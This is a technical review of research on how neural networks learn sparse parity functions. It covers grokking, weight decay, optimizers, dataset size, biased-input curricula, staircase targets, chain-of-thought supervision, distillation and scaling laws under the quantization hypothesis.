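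With 1% of the data, the best network won on only 2 of the 16 tasks. Greater width and sparse initialization helped networks learn from small tables, but random forests kept their advantage where data was scarcest. Edelman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. The results also do not show that the networks improved for the same reason as on parity, because nobody knows in advance which columns of a real table are relevant or whether a few neurons happened to start out connected to them.

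## Learning from a fixed dataset: memorizing before generalizing

Sparse parity produces two different delays, and both end in a sudden rise in accuracy. During the online plateau, the training loss stays flat because the network cannot yet predict the labels. Before grokking, the network already fits its fixed training set, so its training loss is close to zero, but its accuracy on new examples stays near 50%.

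The two delays also differ in what changes the weights. Once the hinge loss is zero on every training example, its gradient is also zero, so only weight decay changes the weights.

Barak and colleagues found grokking on datasets with far fewer than $n^k$ examples. They trained a ReLU network of width 100 with batches of 32, and varied only the dataset size and the strength of weight decay. On large datasets, accuracy on training examples and on new examples rose together. On smaller ones, the network fitted the training set first and generalized much later, and on the smallest it never found the parity. Edelman and colleagues also saw grokking near the success frontier. Stronger weight decay let the network learn from fewer examples, but training failed altogether when the decay was too strong.

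### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside a network as it grokked. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,000 on $(40,3)$-parity with 1,000 examples, using the hinge loss, batches of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. They repeated this five times with new training sets and initial weights, and measured accuracy on 100 test strings.

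The 1,000 labels are far more than enough to identify the hidden set, but the network has 42,000 weights and offsets and can fit the labels in many ways unrelated to the parity. Training accuracy reached 100% early, while test accuracy stayed near chance before jumping to 100%.

Merrill and colleagues used pruning to find out which neurons produced the predictions. At each point in training, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and kept the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that still gave the same prediction as the full network on every input they checked. They called this group the active subnetwork. Before the jump it was dense, with many neurons. At the jump it became orders of magnitude smaller, and it ended with six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two.

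They then traced the final group back through training and compared it with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The average weight size was similar in all three groups until shortly before the jump, when the final group's weights began to grow rapidly. At the jump, these few neurons alone began to reproduce the full network's predictions, while the other neurons did so less and less well. The neurons that had dominated when the network first fitted the training set shrank toward zero. The pattern was the same with a weight decay of 0.001 and on $(40,4)$-parity.

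Merrill and colleagues chose the final group because its weights were large at the end, so those weights had to outgrow the others at some point. The timing of that growth is more informative. They think the growth probably causes the jump, but they did not test this, for example by holding those neurons' weights fixed. Weight size is also an incomplete measure of what a neuron learns, because a neuron can shift weight from irrelevant bits to relevant ones without changing its total.

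The sizes of the final groups suggest how the network computes the parity. Three bits have eight possible patterns, and with signs $s_1, s_2, s_3 = \pm 1$ the neuron

$$\sigma(s_1x_1 + s_2x_2 + s_3x_3 - 2)$$

activates only when the three relevant bits match those signs. Eight such neurons, each with output weight $s_1s_2s_3$, add up to the parity exactly. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and they speculate that their networks learn one of these two designs. A four-neuron design exists too, but training never found it.

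"Memorizing" is a loose description of the earlier phase. Merrill and colleagues also trained a small transformer on arithmetic tasks. Before it grokked addition, its accuracy on new sums was above chance and matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with their terms swapped. The network had apparently learned that the order of the terms doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, its accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

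### How weight decay settles the competition

A short calculation shows why neurons compete and what weight decay contributes. Let $s$ be the length of the vector made up of a neuron's incoming weights and offset, and let $u$ be its output weight. Under gradient flow, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ drives $|u|$ and $s$ toward the same value. Once they are equal, the neuron's size changes at the relative rate

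$$\frac{1}{s}\frac{ds}{dt} = \operatorname{sign}(u)\, g - \lambda, \qquad g = \frac1m \sum_{i:\; y_i f(x_i) < 1} y_i\, \sigma(\bar w \cdot x_i + \bar b) ,$$

where $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ are the incoming weights and offset divided by $s$. The quantity $g$ measures how well the neuron's activity matches the labels, and it counts only the examples that the hinge loss still penalizes. A neuron grows exponentially if its match with the labels exceeds $\lambda$, and otherwise it shrinks. When one group of neurons fits an example, that example drops out of the sum for all the others.

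A neuron that memorizes relies on chance correlations in the sample. Among $m$ random examples, each bit has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt m$ with the label, although the true correlation is zero. A neuron that adds up these chance correlations has a $g$ of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n/m}$ at the start of training, when every example still counts. For $n = 40$, that is 0.10 with 1,000 examples and 0.03 with 10,000. A neuron that computes $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ on the three relevant bits has a $g$ of 0.125 for any dataset size. The comparison is rough, since other memorizing neurons may do better, but it shows why more data favors learning the parity.

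The memorizing neurons nevertheless form first, because the accidental correlations appear in the gradient immediately, while the signal on the relevant bits is weak until a neuron's weights have moved toward them. By then the network has fitted most of the examples, so few still contribute to $g$, and even a neuron with the right inputs grows slowly. Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2023, in which the generalizing solution forms late but replaces the memorizing one because it produces the same output with smaller weights.

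Weight decay is slow too. With the settings Merrill and colleagues used, standard weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that receives no gradient takes about 700 steps, or 22 passes through the data, to halve.

The network keeps its memorizing solution if weight decay is too weak, and cannot keep any solution if decay is too strong. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps these outcomes for a different task, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 23. The experiment trained one small network 7,560 times from identical initial weights, once for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. In a representative run with decay of 0.00003, the network memorized the training set and never generalized. With 0.0001 it grokked, reaching 90% accuracy on unseen sums after 8,300 steps. With 0.001 it fitted the training set and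 later lost the fit. The learning rates of these three runs also differed, by less than a factor of three.

Every step in these runs used the whole training set, so the gradients contained no sampling noise. Grokking on this task therefore does not need the random noise that explanations based on Langevin dynamics rely on.

### Equalizing the directions of the gradient

If grokking is late because useful changes to the weights happen slowly, an optimizer that speeds them up should shorten the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* tests this idea. The gradient of the hidden layer is a matrix $G$ with one row per neuron and one column per input. A standard decomposition writes it as a sum of separate patterns of change, each with its own strength $c_j$, and the method sets every strength to 1:

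$$G = \sum_j c_j\, a_j b_j^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde G = \sum_j a_j b_j^\top .$$

The motivation comes from a linear classifier with two inputs. One input determines the label, and the other is irrelevant and has a small variance $\varepsilon$. The classifier starts with a large weight on the irrelevant input. The training points lie far from the boundary between the classes, so the classifier fits them once it learns the weight on the relevant input. The test points lie close to the boundary, so the classifier labels them correctly only after the irrelevant weight has shrunk. The gradient on that weight is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so shrinking it takes about $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps. Equalizing the two directions removes the dependence on $\varepsilon$.

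On sparse parity, the method reached 95% accuracy in far fewer epochs than ordinary SGD:

| Task | SGD, epochs | Equalized, epochs | SGD, seconds | Equalized, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400,2) | 7,873 | 109 | 409 | 28 |
| (100,3) | 1,784 | 115 | 89 | 36 |
| (50,4) | 5,273 | 254 | 253 | 51 |

The saving in time is smaller because the decomposition makes each epoch take four to six times as long. A less compute-intensive variant, which only rescales each column of the gradient, needed 120 epochs on $(100,3)$-parity but never reached 95% on $(50,4)$.

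These runs do not isolate the effect of giving every direction equal strength, because setting every strength to 1 also makes the whole update much larger whenever the raw gradient is small, and larger steps alone might shorten the delay. The linear example does not settle this either, since its inputs are fixed and it has no features to learn. Muon, an optimizer that developers have used to train large language models, performs an operation similar to setting every strength to 1.

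### Features and readout learn at different speeds

A network could grok late because its hidden features start to change late, or because they change slowly from the beginning. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues argued in 2023 that grokking occurs when a network switches from fitting the data mostly with its final linear layer, or readout, while its hidden features stay nearly fixed, to changing those features. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested a strict version of this account in *Two Speeds of Learning* by measuring the hidden features and the readout separately on $(40,3)$-parity, modular addition, and permutation composition.

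The researchers judged the features by projecting them onto random subspaces and measuring how many dimensions were needed for a linear boundary to usually separate the classes. A smaller number means that the features separate the classes more robustly. The number fell throughout training, so the features were already improving before the jump. On training inputs, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall came before accuracy on new examples began to rise, depending on the task and the network. On test inputs the share was 5% to 50%, so in some cases nearly all of the improvement on these inputs came during or after the jump.

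The readout learned mainly from the training set. Chou and colleagues measured how closely the similarities between feature vectors matched the similarities between labels, which indicates how quickly a linear readout could learn from those features. The match was much better on training examples than on test examples, and the difference was usually largest after the network fitted the training set but before it began to generalize. The difference was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. This fits the results of Merrill and colleagues, since features can improve for a long time before the neurons that carry them grow large enough to control the output.

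Some late rises in accuracy have other causes. Chou and colleagues re-examined a well-known example of grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its setup multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The features got worse early in training, and the final accuracy was about 80%, whereas a simple classifier reaches nearly 98% on the full task. The delay disappeared with ordinary initial weights and the full training set.

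### When more examples slow training

More data makes memorizing harder, but it can also make training slower. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on $(20,6)$-parity with full-batch gradient descent. Training took 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but more than 2,000 steps and about a hundred times as much computation with all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

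Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the same accidental correlations that make memorizing possible. These correlations are larger in smaller samples and make the output weights grow early, which speeds up learning in the first layer. To test this, they first trained on a small dataset with random labels and then switched to the large dataset with correct ones. The network learned about as fast as if the labels had been correct from the start. Better initial weights or separate learning rates for the two layers removed most or all of the advantage of small datasets.

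Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared Transformers with multilayer perceptrons, the ordinary fully connected networks of the earlier experiments. Half of the input bits were relevant, so these parities were not sparse. Each perceptron had three layers and each Transformer three blocks. Both trained for up to 10,000 steps with batches of 256, and Paren repeated every setting at least five times. The perceptrons improved with more data. With 8,000 examples they reliably learned parities on up to 16 bits, and with 80,000 they managed 22. The Transformers did best with 8,000 examples and then got worse. The table gives their average accuracy in percent:

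| Training examples | 12 bits, training | 12 bits, test | 18 bits, training | 18 bits, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 53.7 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 88.9 | 75.7 |
| 24,000 | 99.9 | 100 | 59.4 | 54.9 |
| 80,000 | 95.0 | 97.5 | 50.6 | 50.1 |
| Fresh at every step | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Both kinds of delay appear in the results for 18 bits. With 2,400 examples, the Transformers memorized the training set but had not generalized by the end of training. With 80,000 examples, they could not predict the labels they trained on, as during the plateau in online training.

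Paren attributes the slowdown to the greater diversity of the data, but the results for 12 bits suggest a narrower cause. There are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and a random sample of 24,000 contains 99.7% of them. The last three rows therefore cover nearly the same strings, yet training accuracy falls from 99.9% to 50%. The main difference is that larger samples represent the strings more evenly, which fits the explanation by Liu and colleagues. They also found the slowdown in perceptrons, but a perceptron that needs 2,000 steps instead of 1,500 still finishes well within Paren's limit.

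Paren also let the number of steps grow with the dataset, so that the network saw each example about 320 times. The longest parity the Transformers learned then rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. At 22 bits, training accuracy was still lower with 240,000 examples (77%) than with 24,000 (90%), despite ten times as many steps. Paren takes this to mean that the slowdown persists. But test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset (70% against 60%), so the smaller one may have been easier to memorize. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the best schedule Paren tried used only a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training.

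The comparison does not show that the architecture alone causes the difference. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and a third of the learning rate. Paren also trained only the Transformers with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and a cap on gradient size. Paren repeated some of the Transformer runs at the perceptrons' learning rate and saw the same rise and fall, but trained every network with Adam or a close variant. Liu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate or larger initial values for the Transformer's attention weights narrowed the gap between small and large datasets, so part of the slowdown may come from the settings.

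## What makes parities easy to learn

Sparse parity is hard to learn when the input bits are uniformly random, a partly correct set of bits predicts the label no better than chance, and the examples include no intermediate results. Relaxing any one of these conditions can make even long parities easy for gradient descent.

### Biased inputs

Suppose each input bit is independently $+1$ with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so that its mean is $\mu$ instead of 0. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit leaves the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits, which has mean $\mu^{k-1}$. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a parity of $k+1$ bits, with mean $\mu^{k+1}$. Subtracting the product of the two separate means, which is also $\mu^{k+1}$, gives the covariance:

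$$\operatorname{Cov}(y, x_i) = \begin{cases} \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} & \text{if } i \in S, \\ 0 & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

For $k = 3$ and $\mu = 0.1$, each bit is $+1$ 55% of the time, and the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is 0.0099. About 10,000 examples reduce the sampling noise to this size, regardless of the input length $n$. With uniform inputs, the benchmark $n^{k-1}$ is also 10,000 at $n = 100$, but it rises to 100 million at $n = 10{,}000$. In general, biased inputs provide a stronger signal than uniform ones once $\mu$ exceeds about $1/\sqrt n$.

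*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses inputs with a much stronger signal. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are either all $+1$ or all $-1$, and because $k$ is odd, the label has the same value. Each relevant bit therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time, and each irrelevant bit 50%. Daniely and Malach proved that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns these parities when the input is long enough. A linear predictor on fixed features would need the number of features or the norm of its weight vector to grow exponentially with $k$. However, the input distribution depends on $S$. Any two relevant bits agree 75% of the time, so a learner could find them without labels.

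A bias shared by all the bits contains no such hint. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) uses one to build a curriculum, a training schedule that presents easier examples first. The network trains on biased strings first and uniform ones afterwards. It needs the second stage because it can learn from biased strings which bits matter without learning to compute their parity on uniform strings. If 97.5% of the bits are $+1$, a string of 100 bits has 2.5 negative bits on average, and the network almost never trains on one with 50, the typical number in a uniform string.

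For even $k$, they prove that a two-layer ReLU network with about $k$ neurons learns the parity in about $n^3k^8$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error. Neither exponent grows with $k$, so learning parities of many bits becomes feasible too. The proof relies on large batches and a variant of the hinge loss that subtracts the average label and output. With the ordinary hinge loss, the bound is about $n^{19}$.

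They also trained a more ordinary network of 100 neurons on a parity of 20 bits among 100, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ candidate sets. With the curriculum, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. With uniform inputs alone, it was still no better than chance after 25,000. During the biased phase, the error on uniform strings stayed at 50%, then dropped quickly after the switch. When the bias faded gradually instead, the error fell slowly, without a plateau.

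The bias can also be too strong. On a parity of 10 bits among 100, training took more than 100,000 steps when the initial share of positive bits was close to 50%, or when it was 0.1% or 99.9%. At 99.9%, about 90% of the strings have no negative bits and so contain no information about $S$.

This curriculum needs a source of labelled examples with a chosen bias. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) instead started from a single dataset that mixes a few strongly biased strings with many uniform ones. The learner counts the negative bits in each string and trains first on the strings with the fewest. In most of their experiments, 99% of the bits in the biased strings were positive, so about 37% of these 100-bit strings had exactly one negative bit. The label of such a string shows whether the negative bit's position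 belongs to $S$, because it is $-1$ if so and $+1$ if not.

The order of the examples mattered most when 1% of the strings were biased. In that case, 100,000 examples were enough with the curriculum for every parity order tested. On a parity of order 5, ordinary training needed about a million examples when biased strings were very rare. When half of the strings were biased, the curriculum slowed training.

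They also proved that for parities of order 6 or more, if only about one string in $n^4$ is biased, the curriculum takes about $n$ training steps, while training in random order takes at least about $n^2$. The lower bound applies only to noisy gradients and large batches. The dataset must contain at least about $n^5$ strings to include enough biased ones, so the theorem shows that the curriculum saves steps, but not necessarily data.

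A curriculum of this kind can also direct training toward the wrong bits. Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions that equal one parity on strings with few positive bits and a different parity on the rest. Strings of the first kind contain no information about the second parity. They prove that for any curriculum that has a fixed number of stages and ends on uniform inputs, noisy gradient descent fails on some function of this type when the second parity's order grows with $n$.

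### Staircases and leaps

A label can also give partial credit on uniform inputs. Consider

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 ,$$

whose last term is a parity of order 3. Under the correlation loss, the size of a neuron's gradient on bit $i$ is proportional to that of $\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_i\,h(x)]$, where $h(x)$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. The first bit correlates with the label by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Suppose a neuron has come to activate exactly when $x_1 = 1$. Then $h(x) = (1+x_1)/2$, and

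$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_2\,h(x)] = \tfrac12, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\,y\,x_3\,h(x)] = 0 .$$

The second bit now has a large gradient, and the third still has none. Once the neuron activates only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the average for the third bit rises to $\tfrac14$. None of these signals shrinks as $n$ grows. Researchers call a function like this a staircase, because learning each bit makes the next one easier to learn.

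In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe and colleagues extend this idea to functions with larger gaps between their terms. Write the target as a sum of parities and add these terms one at a time, in the order that keeps the steps as small as possible. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term brings in. Their conjecture of about $n^{k-1}$ steps for a single parity is a special case of a broader one: about $n^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps for any target that depends on a fixed number of bits, apart from a few exceptional choices of coefficients. At $n = 100$, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

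| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ | 6 | 10 billion |

Adding a term of order 3 to the parity of order 6 reduces the predicted number of steps by a factor of a million, even though the new function depends on the same six bits and looks more complicated.

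Abbe and colleagues tested this picture on 100-bit inputs, with a target whose terms involve 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each term including all the bits of the one before. The error fell in stages, with a plateau before each new group of bits. The largest leap is 5, from 9 bits to 14, so the predicted number of steps is about $n^4$, compared with $n^{13}$ for the 14-bit parity alone.

Kernel methods, like neural networks, can benefit from staircases, but only if the kernel changes during training. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) fit a kernel predictor, measure how sensitive the predictor is to each input, rescale the inputs accordingly and fit again on fresh data. Their method needs slightly more than $n^{\text{leap}-1/2}$ examples. The advantage therefore comes from the structure of the target, and any learner that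 can reuse the bits it has already found may benefit.

Biased inputs help for a closely related reason. If every bit has mean $\mu$, write $x_i = \mu + c_i$, where $c_i$ has mean zero. The parity of three bits then becomes

$$x_1x_2x_3 = c_1c_2c_3 + \mu\,(c_1c_2 + c_1c_3 + c_2c_3) + \mu^2\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3) + \mu^3 ,$$

which contains terms of every order and has leap 1.

Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, show that the same happens to almost any function of a few bits. They choose the mean of each input bit at random between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. For a fixed $\eta$, a two-layer network learns the function from about $n^2$ examples with high probability, whatever its leap on uniform inputs. The resources needed grow as a power of $1/\eta$, with an exponent that increases with $k$, so very small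 biases make learning hard again. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) had already found that most sets of independent biases make parities of $\log n$ bits learnable by its training method.

For any fixed set of biases, some functions remain hard to learn, such as $c_1c_2c_3$ with the biases above. But such functions are rare, and a small change in the biases makes them easy. In an experiment with the target $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6$ and $n = 50$, the plateaus gradually disappeared as $\eta$ rose from 0 to 0.5.

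### Intermediate answers

The third way to make a parity easy to learn is to show the learner the intermediate steps. For example, the parity of eight bits can be computed by multiplying the bits in four pairs, multiplying the four results in two pairs, and then multiplying the last two results. Each step is a parity of only two values. Writing out the intermediate results before the answer is a simple form of chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models produce.

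*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) analyzes a one-layer transformer trained on such chains. To compute each new value, the network uses attention to take a weighted average of the earlier ones. A fixed function then maps an average of $\pm 1$ to 1 and an average of 0 to $-1$. If the weight is split equally between two bits, the average is $\pm 1$ when they are equal and 0 when they differ, so the function outputs their product. Training therefore only has to find the right two positions for each step.

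At the start, attention is spread evenly. The gradient on the two correct positions is about $n^{-2}$ in size, and with slightly more than $n^2$ examples it stands out from the rest. Kim and Suzuki prove that one large gradient step then learns the parity for any $k$ that is a power of two, even when $k$ is proportional to $n$. This assumes teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier values during training instead of its own. Without it, about $\log_2 k$ gradient steps are enough, but the network needs an added filter that blocks later steps of its computation until the earlier ones work.

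Their experiments used 64-bit inputs, 100,000 examples and parities of up to 32 bits. For the longest parity, the chain replaces a search over $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ sets with 31 searches over at most 4,371 pairs each. A network trained only on the final answer learned nothing. With teacher forcing, the average error over the chain fell steadily after a short delay, but the error of the final answer dropped suddenly, and only when the last step became learnable.

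The theorem uses a model designed to suit the task, with the function that combines two bits built in and attention that depends only on position. The proven advantage of intermediate answers is also modest for datasets of polynomial size. With about $n^{11+\varepsilon}$ examples and equally imprecise gradients, the lower bound without intermediate answers is only about $n^{\varepsilon/4}$ steps. This lower bound exceeds every polynomial only when the dataset is exponentially large.

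*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning the parity of all the bits with a chain of thought than without one. Chains also help learners that are not limited to gradients. When labels are noisy and $k$ is proportional to $n$, no known efficient algorithm learns from the final answers alone, but *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives an efficient one that learns from chains, even when the chains contain some noise.

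Hiding intermediate answers makes the problem hard again. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that skip written steps and must carry the results internally. If a step's result is missing, the next value depends on four bits instead of two. In their analysis, this raises the number of examples needed for a sequence of $L$ positions from about $L^2$ to about $L^6$.

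Removing the steps gradually can avoid this. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers can learn in $\log_2 k$ stages to work without written steps, using slightly more than $n^2$ examples per stage. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the network creates its own intermediate values, although the sequence of targets still supplies the partial answers. The network learns the parity of the first bits, stores the result as an internal token, and combines that token with the next bit in the following phase.

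Showing part of a correct solution can also be enough for a model to learn. In the chain-of-parities experiment of Amani and colleagues, the language model at first wrote only the last pair of bits. A random last pair is correct half the time, so the model earned rewards from the start. For each training problem, the method reveals less of the solution after success and more after failure. An earlier method that revealed parts of solutions without adapting took over 20 times as many iterations and reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1. On real mathematics problems, the adaptive method helped base models but not models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

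### A half-trained teacher

Partial signals can also come from another network. In distillation, a small student network trains on the outputs of a larger teacher. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* that an imperfect teacher can help the student learn sparse parity. A perfect teacher adds nothing, because its outputs are the labels the student would have seen anyway.

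They trained a teacher of width 50,000 on $(100,6)$-parity and saved copies at the beginning, middle and end of its sudden improvement, after 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. They then trained students of width 100 on one of these copies for a million steps, and afterward on the finished teacher. Only the students that started with the middle copy reached 100% accuracy. The middle copy's outputs correlated much more with the individual relevant bits than with the irrelevant ones, and these correlations faded as the teacher improved further. The experiment pushed the teacher's output probabilities close to 0 or 1, which removed almost all information about its confidence, so the useful signal was in which answers it got wrong.

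For a fixed $k$ and target error, Panigrahi and colleagues prove that such a student needs a number of examples that grows like $n^2$ rather than $n^{k-1}$. A student that learns only from the finished teacher has no such advantage unless it gets enough examples to use the teacher's few remaining errors. The proof assumes large batches, whereas the experiments used one example at a time. Distillation also doesn't remove the original search, because the teacher first needed about ten million steps to find the bits.

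A real task therefore resembles sparse parity only where signals like these are missing or too weak to detect. The number of possible solutions is a poor guide to difficulty, since the 20-bit parity had $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible solutions and still became learnable when the order of training changed. Predicting a long plateau requires evidence that no small group of features predicts part of the answer and that no examples contain intermediate steps. Whether language data meets these conditions is an empirical question.

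## Many parities at once: sudden steps under a smooth loss

When a network learns a single parity, its loss stays flat and then drops suddenly. The training loss of a large language model instead falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps, examples or parameters. Both patterns can occur together if a model learns many separate skills, each one suddenly but at a different time, and the total loss averages over them.

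Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a task with exactly this structure. In multitask sparse parity, an input begins with a row of control bits, one per task, of which exactly one is on. Then come $n$ random bits, which all the tasks share. If control bit $j$ is on, the label is the parity of that task's own hidden set $S_j$ of $k$ random bits. With control bit 2 on and $S_2 = \{2,7\}$, for example, the label is $x_2x_7$. Some tasks are much more common than others. Task $j$ appears with frequency

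$$p_j \propto j^{-(\alpha+1)} ,$$

a power law in which a larger $\alpha$ makes the rare tasks rarer.

The main experiment used 500 tasks with $n = 100$, $k = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. A batch of 20,000 examples contains about 6,900 examples of the most common task and about one of the rarest. Michaud and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with Adam, in online runs of 200,000 steps and on fixed datasets of 10,000 to five million examples. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for common tasks than for rare ones, while the total loss fell smoothly. Each task also had a rough threshold of data or network width below which the network did not learn it, and the total loss averaged over tasks with different thresholds.

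### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues conjecture that many real prediction problems work like this. Under their quantization hypothesis, a model's performance depends on which discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, it has learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. They also conjecture that how often predictions rely on each quantum follows a power law.

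A power law in the loss follows. Suppose every example relies on exactly one skill and costs a fixed extra amount until the model has learned that skill. Once the model has learned the $J$ most common skills, its excess loss is proportional to the share of examples that rely on the others:

$$L - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{j > J} j^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{J^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $J$ is proportional to the total parameter count $N$, and the excess loss falls like $N^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the rarest skill learned from $m$ examples has a frequency proportional to $1/m$, so $J$ grows like $m^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss falls like $m^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The loss falls with the number of training steps at this same exponent if the time to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_j$.

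The measurements followed power laws, but not always with the predicted exponents. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the loss should have fallen like $T^{-0.29}$ with the number of steps $T$, but it fell like $T^{-0.45}$. This is partly because rare tasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning times proportional to $p_j^{-0.81}$. That alone would change the exponent only to about $-0.35$. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from having only 500 tasks, because the loss reaches zero once the network has learned them all, while a pure power law never does.

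The loss also fell faster than predicted with dataset size when $\alpha$ was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they recorded each network at its lowest total test loss, before it had learned all the tasks it eventually would. When they included the tasks learned later, the number of tasks learned did grow roughly as $m^{1/(\alpha+1)}$.

### A model with an exact solution

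The quantization hypothesis assumes that skills appear suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the sudden appearance from a simplified model of training. Let $g_j(x)$ be the correct label if control bit $j$ is on, and 0 otherwise. The model is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j b_j\, g_j(x) ,$$

with two trainable parameters per skill that stand in for the two layers of a network. Their product $R_j = a_jb_j$ is the strength of skill $j$, which has to grow from nearly 0 to 1. Only one $g_j$ is nonzero on any input, so the squared loss is a sum with one term per skill:

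$$L = \tfrac12 \sum_j p_j\,(1 - R_j)^2 .$$

Under gradient flow, the two parameters obey

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = p_j\, b_j\,(1-R_j), \qquad \frac{db_j}{dt} = p_j\, a_j\,(1-R_j) .$$

If they start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product satisfies

$$\frac{dR_j}{dt} = 2p_j R_j(1-R_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_j(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{R_j(0)} - 1\right) e^{-2p_jt}} .$$

This is the sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, that Saxe and colleagues found for deep linear networks, here for a network with two layers. The two parameters amplify each other, as the relevant weights do when a network learns a single parity.

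The frequency enters only through the product $p_jt$. If all the skills start at the same strength, they follow the same curve at different speeds, and skill $j$ appears at a time proportional to $j^{\alpha+1}$. For $\alpha = 0.6$, the fifth skill appears $5^{1.6} \approx 13$ times later than the first. The table continues this calculation for an endless list of skills, treating each one as a single step:

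| Skill | Time of appearance (first skill = 1) | Share of the remaining loss it removes | Share of the original loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44% | 56% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% | 42% |
| 5 | 13 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 40 | 6% | 18% |
| 100 | 1,585 | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 63,000 | 0.06% | 1.2% |

The first few drops in the loss are large enough to see on a plot, but the hundredth is too small. Skill $j$ removes about $\alpha/j$ of the remaining loss, and the wait for the next skill is about $(\alpha+1)/j$ of the time already elapsed. Dividing the first fraction by the second, and adding a minus sign because the loss is falling, gives the exponent of the loss in time, $-\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the exponent is $-0.375$, so training for ten times as many steps reduces the loss by 58%.

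Later steps also overlap. A rarer skill takes longer both to appear and to rise, while the relative gaps between skills shrink. Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and every skill starts at a millionth of its final strength. Each of the first three skills then reaches 95% of its final strength before the next one reaches 5%, but the fourth does not.

Nam and colleagues derive similar laws for the other resources, each on the assumption that the remaining ones are plentiful:

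| Limiting resource | Number of skills learned | Loss | Exponent at $\alpha = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps $T$ | $T^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $T^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | $-0.375$ |
| Examples $m$ | $m^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ | $m^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ | $-0.375$ |
| Parameters $N$ | $N$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ | $-0.6$ |
| Compute $C = TN$ | $C^{1/(\alpha+2)}$ | $C^{-\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$ | $-0.23$ |

The model can learn a skill from a single example because it only has to scale a function it already has. If skill $j$ appears with frequency $p_j$, a dataset of $m$ examples misses it with probability $(1-p_j)^m \approx e^{-p_jm}$, so the dataset contains examples of most skills with a frequency above $1/m$.

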